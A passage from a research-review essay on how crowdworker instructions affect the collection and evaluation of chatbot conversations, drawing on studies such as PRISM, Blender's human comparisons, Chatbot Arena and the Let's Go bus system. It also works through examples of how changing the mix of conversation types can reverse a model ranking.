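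In two of these groups, the requester replied within three minutes to confirm or correct the guess. In the other two, workers went ahead with their guesses.

| What workers could do | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 39% |
| Ask a question, then follow their own guess | 41% |
| Edit the instructions, then follow their own guess | 40% |
| Ask a question and wait for a reply | 63% |
| Edit the instructions and wait for a reply | 64% |

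Letting workers guess what unclear instructions meant made no significant difference to accuracy, but a reply from the requester raised it by more than 20 percentage points. Manam and Quinn say that workers noticed most of the ambiguities but often picked the wrong interpretation. When a task asked for the price of an iPhone, for example, workers in the US and India answered in their own currencies. Laziness alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, since many workers had noticed the problem and had a financial incentive to solve it.

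The researchers chose tasks full of ambiguities and played the requester themselves, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary tasks. The experiment also tested the value of a requester's answer rather than better initial wording. But it suggests that requesters shouldn't count on careful workers to figure out what they meant.

### Finding ambiguities before the task begins

A requester can also ask a few workers to try the task first. In *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017) had seven experienced requesters each design three tasks: classifying websites by their stance on marijuana, finding answers on web pages and summarising a video. A small group of workers tried the tasks and gave feedback. One complained that the summary task "doesn't say what format you want, how long it should be". The requesters then revised their designs, and the researchers randomly assigned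 new workers to the original or revised version.

The requesters compared pairs of results without knowing which version had produced them. They preferred the revised version's results 51 times and the original's 31 times, a significant difference. But all 82 judgements came from the same seven people, who may have had consistent preferences. Also, 49% of the comments were about the interface and accessibility, so better wording probably explains only part of the improvement.

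Bragg and colleagues built a tool that organises this kind of feedback. Workers point out confusing cases and suggest additions to the instructions, and the software groups the suggestions for the requester. Eleven people used it to write instructions for one of two labelling tasks, and used a tool without worker feedback for the other. Most preferred the version with feedback, but the effect on their instructions was uncertain:

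- For a task about travel websites, they wrote longer instructions with feedback, averaging 1,672 characters against 1,110, and included more examples (4.6 against 2.6). The p-values were 0.10 and 0.11. On a task about pictures of cars, there was no significant difference in either.
- Two experts scored the car instructions higher, one by 4.0 to 2.8 and the other by 3.2 to 2.0, with p-values of 0.11. They found no difference for the travel task.

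These differences miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05, though the paper calls them "weakly significant". The experts scored how many ambiguous cases the instructions covered, not whether workers understood the instructions. Instructions that cover more cases should help people who read them, but this study doesn't test that.

Pradhan and colleagues asked workers to search the internet for images that the instructions did not clearly cover. The requester then labelled some of these images and added them to the instructions as examples. In experiments on six image-labelling tasks, this improved accuracy, and the ambiguous examples helped more than random ones. If the task were to label images of dogs, for instance, a toy dog would probably be a more helpful example than a spaniel because workers would otherwise have to decide for themselves whether it counts.

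Software can find some ambiguities in instructions without help from workers. In a study by Manam and colleagues, 20 people who had never written crowdsourcing tasks wrote 60 sets of instructions, then revised them after seeing warnings from a program. A typical warning was about which units an answer should use. When 439 workers did the original or revised tasks, the odds of a correct result were 1.58 times as high with the revised instructions. If half the results were correct with the original instructions, about 61% would be correct with the revised ones. Workers also finished faster with the revised instructions, in a median of 111 seconds compared with 118.

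The requesters judged only 154 of the program's 330 warnings useful. No group revised without warnings, so the requesters might have improved their instructions just by rereading them. Most of the program's checks look for details such as dates, place names and phone numbers, which matter little in a chat. Its checks for vague quantities and contradictions are more relevant, but only one of its 14 warnings about contradictions was useful. A person would be more likely than the program to notice the contradiction in an instruction to "chat naturally but ask about every item on the list".

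### What workers ask for

In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 26.3% of workers said difficulty understanding a task affected whether they started it, and 31.6% said it affected how much effort they made. Poor wording may therefore produce behaviour that looks like laziness, because a worker who can't tell what the requester wants may see little point in trying hard.

Researchers surveyed US crowdworkers and received 207 responses, of which they dropped 59 for spam or missing answers. When a question was confusing, 69.1% of the remaining workers wanted to know its purpose, 50.0% wanted more context, and 34.9% wanted to know which platform would use their answers. One respondent complained that requesters often provide no examples or only "super basic, obvious examples". The survey recorded what workers thought would help and did not test whether it would have improved their work.

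Workers' requests to know the purpose of a task are difficult to grant when the task is a conversation. Knowing what the labels are for probably helps someone label a review, but a worker who learns that a chat is a test of the bot's consistency may start probing the bot instead of chatting normally. A requester who wants ordinary conversation might describe the purpose only in general terms beforehand and explain the rest afterwards.

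Unclear instructions also make workers worry about their pay. A worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of labelling misogynistic tweets, felt uncomfortable without definite instructions and usually asked the requester for more. Requesters had previously rejected this worker's labels after giving too little guidance. Not everyone asks for help. In the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, about 27% of workers completed more than half of the unclear tasks they encountered, so workers may finish a task without understanding it.

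### Revising a vague instruction

Suppose a requester wants to know whether a chatbot uses what people have told it, and writes:

"Chat naturally with the bot about a holiday and see how well it remembers things."

One worker takes "things" to mean what they tell the bot. They say they are going to Lisbon with their father, who uses a wheelchair. After chatting about food and the weather for a while, they ask for a plan for the first day. The bot suggests a walk up several flights of steps, so the worker concludes that it has forgotten the wheelchair.

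Another worker takes "things" to mean facts about the destination. They also choose Lisbon, but ask which river runs through the city, when the great earthquake happened and what the old trams are called. The bot answers correctly, and the worker concludes that its memory is excellent.

Both workers followed the instruction and chatted about a holiday. The second chat is useless for the requester's purpose because it contains nothing personal for the bot to remember. An attention check would not have caught this problem, and the worker might well have rated the instruction as clear.

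The smallest fix is to replace the ambiguous word:

"Chat naturally with the bot about a holiday and see how well it remembers what you have told it."

This adds four words and rules out the quiz about Lisbon. It still leaves people free to decide what to mention and when to come back to it. Some might mention the wheelchair and ask about it in the very next message, which is hardly a test of memory. A requester who needs a longer gap could be more exact:

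"Early in the chat, tell the bot something that affects your holiday. Talk about other parts of the trip for at least five of your own messages. Then ask for a suggestion that should take it into account, without reminding the bot."

The phrase "your own messages" avoids ambiguity about what counts as an exchange. The instruction deliberately gives no example of something that affects a holiday. Parmar and colleagues' findings on examples suggest that if it mentioned a food allergy, many workers would probably mention one too.

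To test the revisions, the requester could randomly assign each worker one of the three versions and ask afterwards what they were supposed to find out. Someone who didn't know which version each worker had seen could then count how many workers returned to an earlier detail. If the exact version improved workers' explanations of the task but not their chats, the remaining problem would probably be effort rather than wording.

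### Does more exact wording cost attention or naturalness?

Longer instructions may discourage people from accepting a task. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, the version that explained why work could be rejected had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. The share of viewers who accepted the task was 45 percentage points lower with this version than with the control. Wu and Quinn attribute the drop to length, but this was also the only version that gave reasons for rejection, which could have worried people. Either way, adding a lot of text may change who accepts the task as well as inform workers better.

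More detail can also make the work harder. The worker who wanted more guidance on labelling tweets found that the extra detail took longer to apply, because "there's going to be more thinking that goes to it". That may be worth the time in a labelling task, but a worker who keeps checking a list of rules during a chat may respond less to what the partner has just said. This seems likely, especially if the rules concern every message, though none of these experiments measured it.

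But clearer instructions don't have to be long. The first revision of the holiday instruction removes the main ambiguity with four extra words. The second revision gives every worker the same plan to follow, which suits a memory test but not a study of how people normally talk about their holidays.

Requesters sometimes leave a term open on purpose. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which annotators labelled toxic language. The researchers first did 50 tasks each, then ran small pilots with slightly different instructions and asked annotators what was unclear. They still left the definition of toxicity somewhat open, because they wanted annotators to draw on their own experience and believed that overly specific instructions don't improve subjective work. A requester who wants workers to decide what is natural can likewise leave "chat naturally" open.

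A pilot is a good way to find out which words workers need explained. Huynh and colleagues recommend one in their guide to *DialCrowd 2.0*, a tool that also prompts requesters to add counterexamples and lets workers comment on the instructions. They did not test whether these measures change the resulting conversations. Only 14 of the papers reviewed in *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023), or 8.2%, gave refining the instructions as a reason for running a pilot, so readers of a dataset usually can't tell whether anyone checked how workers understood the task.

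## Do instructions change the result of an evaluation, and does it hold for ordinary use?

Requesters usually evaluate chatbots to find out how good each one is, or which is best. Researchers have found cases where new instructions raised or lowered every chatbot's score without changing the ranking, which would matter little to someone choosing between two of them. They have also found cases where the ranking changed.

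### Blender against people

Facebook released the chatbot Blender, an early version of BlenderBot, in April 2020. Its developers had judges compare Blender's conversations with conversations between two people. The judges preferred the best version of Blender 49% of the time, so by this test it was about as good as a person. But the conversations between people, which Google had collected for its own chatbot, Meena, were nearly all small talk.

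For Study II, Doğruöz and Skantze tried Blender on other speech events. One tester held 16 conversations with Blender and 16 with a stranger, each with a different speech event, such as complaining, asking a favour or making plans. The tester was told to keep pursuing the speech event even if Blender's answers made no sense. The stranger didn't know which speech event was coming, but was told to cooperate and to forget the earlier conversations.

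Ten judges then read the two conversations for each speech event side by side, with five judges for each pair. They believed both partners were chatbots and answered three questions on a scale from −3 (definitely Blender) to 3 (definitely the human). The table shows the average ratings for some of the speech events.

| Speech event | Which was more coherent? | Which sounds more human? | Which would you prefer for a long conversation? |
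|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Conflict | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Small talk | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Decision-making | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gossip | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Persuading | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Average of all 16* | *2.2* | *2.0* | *1.9* |

None of the averages favoured Blender, and most favoured the human strongly. The judges said Blender's conversations were less coherent and often changed topic abruptly. Doğruöz and Skantze suggest that small talk hides this weakness, because people expect it to jump between topics and politely overlook an odd remark.

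The judges preferred the human to Blender by 1.8 points in small talk, almost as much as the average of 1.9 in the other 15 speech events. If Blender had matched people at small talk, its rating there would have been close to zero. Each rating comes from a single pair of conversations, so Blender's small-talk conversation may have been unusually poor. But the change of speech event can't be the main reason for the gap between this study and the earlier 49%.

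The new rating scale is also unlikely to be the reason. The developers had made judges choose one conversation or the other, while this scale also recorded how strongly judges preferred their choice. Judges who were evenly split would still have averaged about zero.

The tester's instruction to persist may have mattered more. In the decision-making conversation, the tester asked Blender how they should spend $1,000 together. Blender talked about video games and cashier's cheques, then asked whether the tester had any pets and mentioned a cat named Mittens. Someone making small talk might have asked about the cat, and the conversation would have seemed friendly enough. The tester kept returning to the money, which made it obvious that Blender had lost track of the topic. This fairly tests whether a chatbot can stick to a purpose, but it reveals failures that a more easygoing user might hardly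 notice.

The tester also knew which partner was the chatbot, partly because Blender took about 30 seconds to reply, and may have unintentionally treated the two partners differently. All the conversations depended on this one person's style. Doğruöz and Skantze also used a smaller version of Blender instead of the best one, though its developers had found little difference between the two versions.

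They propose a better test for future studies. Researchers would take a conversation between two people, stop it at some point and have the chatbot write the next reply. Judges would then compare that reply with the person's actual reply. Both replies would follow the same messages, so the tester couldn't affect the comparison by treating the chatbot and the person differently.

### Rankings by type of conversation in PRISM

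PRISM provides stronger evidence, because up to four randomly chosen models answered each participant's opening message, so models were compared on the same message. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using the balanced subset of 6,669 conversations, with equal numbers of each type.

They first turned the ratings into head-to-head contests, counting a difference of up to five points out of 100 as a tie. The ranking method then works like a series of title fights:

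1. Start with any model as the champion.
2. Pick a challenger at random.
3. Replace the champion with the challenger with a probability equal to the share of their contests that the challenger won.
4. Repeat many times. A model's score is the share of the time it spends as champion.

The ranking changed when the researchers looked at each type of conversation separately. The small open model zephyr-7b did very well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones. Anthropic's claude-2 did well in unguided conversations but poorly in controversy-guided ones. A requester who collected only one type could have reached opposite conclusions about which model people preferred, depending on the type.

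Part of the reason may be that some models declined to take a position, which they would rarely need to do in a conversation about recipes. When one participant asked whether Donald Trump should go to jail, claude-2 replied that it had no personal opinion, and the participant gave it 33 out of 100. When another asked whether trans women should be allowed to compete professionally against other women, claude-2 replied that it had no definitive view and received a 6. Across all types of conversation, replies containing a typical refusal phrase scored about nine points lower than otherwise similar replies.

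Kirk and colleagues also report that when at least one model refused, 73% of the time participants chose one that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if one of four models refuses, people choosing at random will pick one of the other three 75% of the time.

The ranking also depended on who was rating. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. With random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models depended largely on chance. For each type of conversation, the balanced subset has about 2,200 conversations from 1,246 people, so the ranking for each type should be much more stable, but a change of one or two places may still be due to chance.

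### How a change in the mix reverses a ranking

An overall ranking is based on average ratings across whatever conversations the requester collected. Suppose people rate two chatbots, A and B, and A scores higher on controversial subjects while B scores higher when people talk about whatever they like.

| Conversations | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 70 | 60 | A |
| Unguided | 60 | 66 | B |
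| Half of each | 65 | 63 | A |
| 20% controversial, 80% unguided | 62 | 64.8 | B |

Neither chatbot changes between the last two rows, and neither do the raters. The requester has only asked for fewer controversial conversations.

The mix at which the lead changes is easy to work out. If *p* is the share of controversial conversations, the average scores are:

A = 70*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 10*p*

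B = 60*p* + 66(1 − *p*) = 66 − 6*p*

A and B tie when 16*p* = 6, or *p* = 0.375, so A leads if more than 37.5% of the conversations are controversial and B leads if fewer are. PRISM's researchers set the share of controversy-guided conversations in the balanced subset at one third, so that share is not an estimate of how much of what people ask chatbots is controversial.

When both chatbots face the same mix of conversations, changing the mix can reverse their order only if each is better at some kind of conversation. If they face different mixes, even a chatbot that is better at every kind can get a lower average score. Suppose C scores 62 on controversial subjects and 72 in unguided chat, while D scores 60 and 70. If 80% of C's conversations are controversial, C averages 64. If only 20% of D's are, D averages 68. This could happen if workers chose their own chatbot and took their hardest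 questions to C. Giving several models the same message, as PRISM did, prevents this.

### Chosen and assigned topics

Changing the topic doesn't always change how chatbots rank. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) compared ten chatbots on Mechanical Turk, using five models, each with and without a persona. Workers sent each chatbot at least ten messages, then rated the conversation on seven qualities, such as whether it was fun and whether the chatbot repeated itself.

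In one run, workers chose the topic, and 84% of those who passed the quality check chose something they liked. In another run, workers had to talk about a statement from a chatbot's persona. The chatbots' overall scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is the maximum.

Ji and colleagues also repeated the run with free choice of topic, using the same instructions but collecting new data. The correlation between those two runs was 0.969, so assigning the topic made no more difference than repeating the experiment.

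A high correlation is easier to get when chatbots vary as much in quality as these did, because almost any test would separate the best from the worst. But even among the six best, the correlation between scores with chosen topics and scores with assigned topics is about 0.92. The same chatbot came first both times, although some of the others swapped places. For example, the version of the winner that had a persona rose from third to second when the topic came from the persona. It may have had more to say about a statement in its own description, but such a small change could easily be chance.

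These results are consistent with PRISM's. Whether workers chose a topic or were given one, they probably had much the same kind of conversation, a friendly chat about somebody's interests. Talking about dogs instead of music gives a chatbot few new ways to fail. PRISM's instructions, however, led people to ask questions that some models answered and others avoided. An instruction seems more likely to change a ranking if it leads to conversations that the chatbots handle differently.

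### Mixing chat with tasks

Some recent evaluations include several kinds of conversation from the start. For Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, 776 people each had a spoken conversation of up to ten minutes with one of seven AI models. The researchers randomly assigned both the model and the kind of conversation:

- *Open chat* (20%), about anything
- *Goal-oriented dialogue* (40%), with a situation and a list of goals adapted from real conversations with chatbots
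- *Tool calling* (40%), in which the assistant had to do something such as send a message or book a flight in a simulated environment

Participants rated their overall satisfaction from 1 to 6. OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio-preview came first with an average of 4.98, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 4.66. Ultravox, an open model, came last with 3.34.

This ranking combines all three kinds of conversation and gives open chat only one fifth of the weight. A company building a companion app might want to give open chat far more weight, but each model had only about 22 open chats out of about 111 conversations. With so few, a gap like the one between the top two models could easily arise by chance.

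The mix of tasks may also have influenced the researchers' conclusions about what people value. Overall satisfaction correlated most strongly with how well the assistant helped people achieve their goals (0.78) and least with how natural it sounded (0.63). Gan and colleagues suggest that people put practical usefulness first. But they had given four fifths of the participants something to accomplish, and promised a $1 bonus for completing goal-oriented tasks on top of at most $2.75 for taking part. People who had come just to talk might have cared more about a natural voice. Even in this study, the most common complaint in participants' comments was robotic-sounding speech.

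### Paid callers and people waiting for a bus

Even varied instructions may not produce the conversations that people have when nobody is paying them. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) tested this with Let's Go, an automated telephone service for bus information in Pittsburgh. The transport authority's customer service line redirected callers to Let's Go when no staff were on duty.

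The researchers recruited 39 students to call the same system from a laboratory. Each student had three tasks, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 p.m. The instructions used maps and pictures so the students would have to choose their own words. The researchers compared 102 of the students' calls with 200 calls from the public.

| | Students | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in which the system gave a result | 80.7% | 67% |
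| Recordings of a turn with only background noise, among callers' first turns | 2% | 20% |
| Typical answer to "What can I do for you?" | A starting point or destination | A bus route number |
| Amount of talk | More turns, and more words per turn | Less of both |
| Other behaviour | Spoke faster and gave more yes-or-no answers | Interrupted, asked for help and used the keypad more often |

By this measure, a test with only students would have made the system look considerably more successful than it was for the public. The measure is also generous, since it counts any call in which the system looked up an answer, even if the answer was that the system didn't cover the route.

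Some of the difference probably comes from the instructions. The tasks gave students a starting point and a destination, so they mentioned both. Many members of the public already knew their route and only wanted to know when the bus was coming. But the students were also in a quiet room with a good telephone line, while other callers may have been standing in the street, worried about missing a bus. The comparison shows how misleading the whole setup can be, but not how much the wording of the tasks contributed.

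Ai and colleagues found that the two sets of calls were similar in other ways. The system asked for and confirmed information about as often in one set as in the other, and callers provided it about as often too. The researchers conclude that either set might do for training a simulated caller that only has to choose its next step, such as answering a question. The students' calls would be a poor guide to how often people interrupt. For real callers, the researchers recommend shorter help messages, because someone who interrupts early will miss the rest.

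Recruited people can also give different scores from ordinary users while agreeing with them on which systems are better. Ji and colleagues describe the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that people talk to through its Alexa devices. Amazon employees who volunteered as judges gave ratings 20% lower on average than ordinary Alexa users did. The two groups' overall scores for the chatbots still had a correlation of 0.93, but Ji and colleagues warn that this is hard to interpret without knowing how many ratings it was based on.

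### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

The ranking of language models can change too. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type whatever they like and vote for the better of two models' answers. Kirk and colleagues used their ranking method to rank the 14 models that appeared in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, once with each dataset. To make the comparison fairer, they repeatedly drew 80 contests for every pair of models from each dataset.

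OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and open models such as zephyr-7b did significantly better. The researchers offer three possible reasons: Chatbot Arena has more coding and other practical tasks, while PRISM has more controversial and cultural questions; PRISM's participants come from more varied backgrounds; and people may behave differently when they are paid.

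PRISM's limit of about 50 words per reply could be another reason, since it would remove much of the advantage of a model that writes good long explanations or working code. Most of the Chatbot Arena votes also came from outside the month in which the researchers collected PRISM.

A useful next step would be to compare Chatbot Arena's ranking with one based only on the unguided conversations in PRISM. If the two rankings became much more alike, the instructions to discuss values and controversy would probably explain a good part of the difference. If they didn't, the participants, the pay or the word limit would be more likely explanations. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard for ordinary use, because many of its visitors come to compare models and may ask questions designed to tell them apart.

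### PRISM and commercial conversations

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a more recent study, compares how people spread a request over several messages in 7,463 PRISM conversations and in 670 from a private collection of commercial conversations. All are in English and contain at least two messages from the user. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, an AI-search company, and argues that such companies should study whole conversations instead of single messages.

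Suppose someone asks for help choosing a laptop, sets a limit of $900, and then asks, "Which is better?" The last message makes little sense alone, and a model given only that message would be missing the budget. Tannenbaum used lists of words and phrases to detect nine kinds of detail, including budgets, locations, comparisons and corrections.

| Share of conversations | Commercial | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
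| The last message leaves out a kind of detail mentioned earlier | 50.3% | 44.8% |
| The last message adds a new kind of detail | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| The last message shows signs of depending on earlier ones | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| No single message contains most of the user's vocabulary | 30.1% | 48.7% |

On the first two measures, PRISM's participants behaved much like the commercial users, which is somewhat reassuring for researchers who use PRISM to study how people build up a request. The two groups differed more clearly on the other two measures. Commercial users were more likely to end with a message that relied on what they had already written, and more likely to put most of their vocabulary into one message.

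The last message contained a median of 35.6% of the user's vocabulary in the commercial conversations and 36.4% in PRISM. Tannenbaum calculated that the lengths of the messages alone would produce medians of 34.4% and 35.6%, so the similarity is weak evidence that people were having the same kind of conversation.

The type of instruction made a modest difference within PRISM. The last message lacked a kind of detail that had appeared earlier in the conversation in 49.0% of the values-guided conversations, 43.0% of the unguided ones and 42.9% of the controversy-guided ones. By this measure, the values-guided conversations were closest to the commercial ones, so the unguided conversations weren't automatically the most realistic. But the conversations also differed in length and subject, so we can't conclude that asking people about their values makes them behave naturally.

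PRISM's rule that every conversation needed at least two messages also limits the comparison. Tannenbaum matched this rule by leaving out commercial conversations with only one message, so the results can't show how often people stop after one answer when nobody has asked them to continue. The commercial collection isn't a random sample of AI use, and the analysis doesn't compare topics, tone or which models people preferred. PRISM might resemble ordinary use in how people add details and still lead to a different ranking of models.

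### Which ordinary use?

Ordinary use also varies. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models, to study how requests differ over time, between groups of users and across regions. An evaluation that matches one company's users this year might not match another company's users, or the same company's users next year.

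A requester who keeps separate results for each type of conversation can adjust for this. If a company found that 10% of its users' conversations were controversial, it could put *p* = 0.1 into the two formulas. A would score 61 and B 65.4, so the company should choose B even if A had won an evaluation with equal numbers of each type. The adjustment assumes that paid workers' controversial conversations resemble those of the company's users. If workers ask about abortion because they need a topic, and users ask because they are facing a decision, the same reply might deserve quite different ratings.
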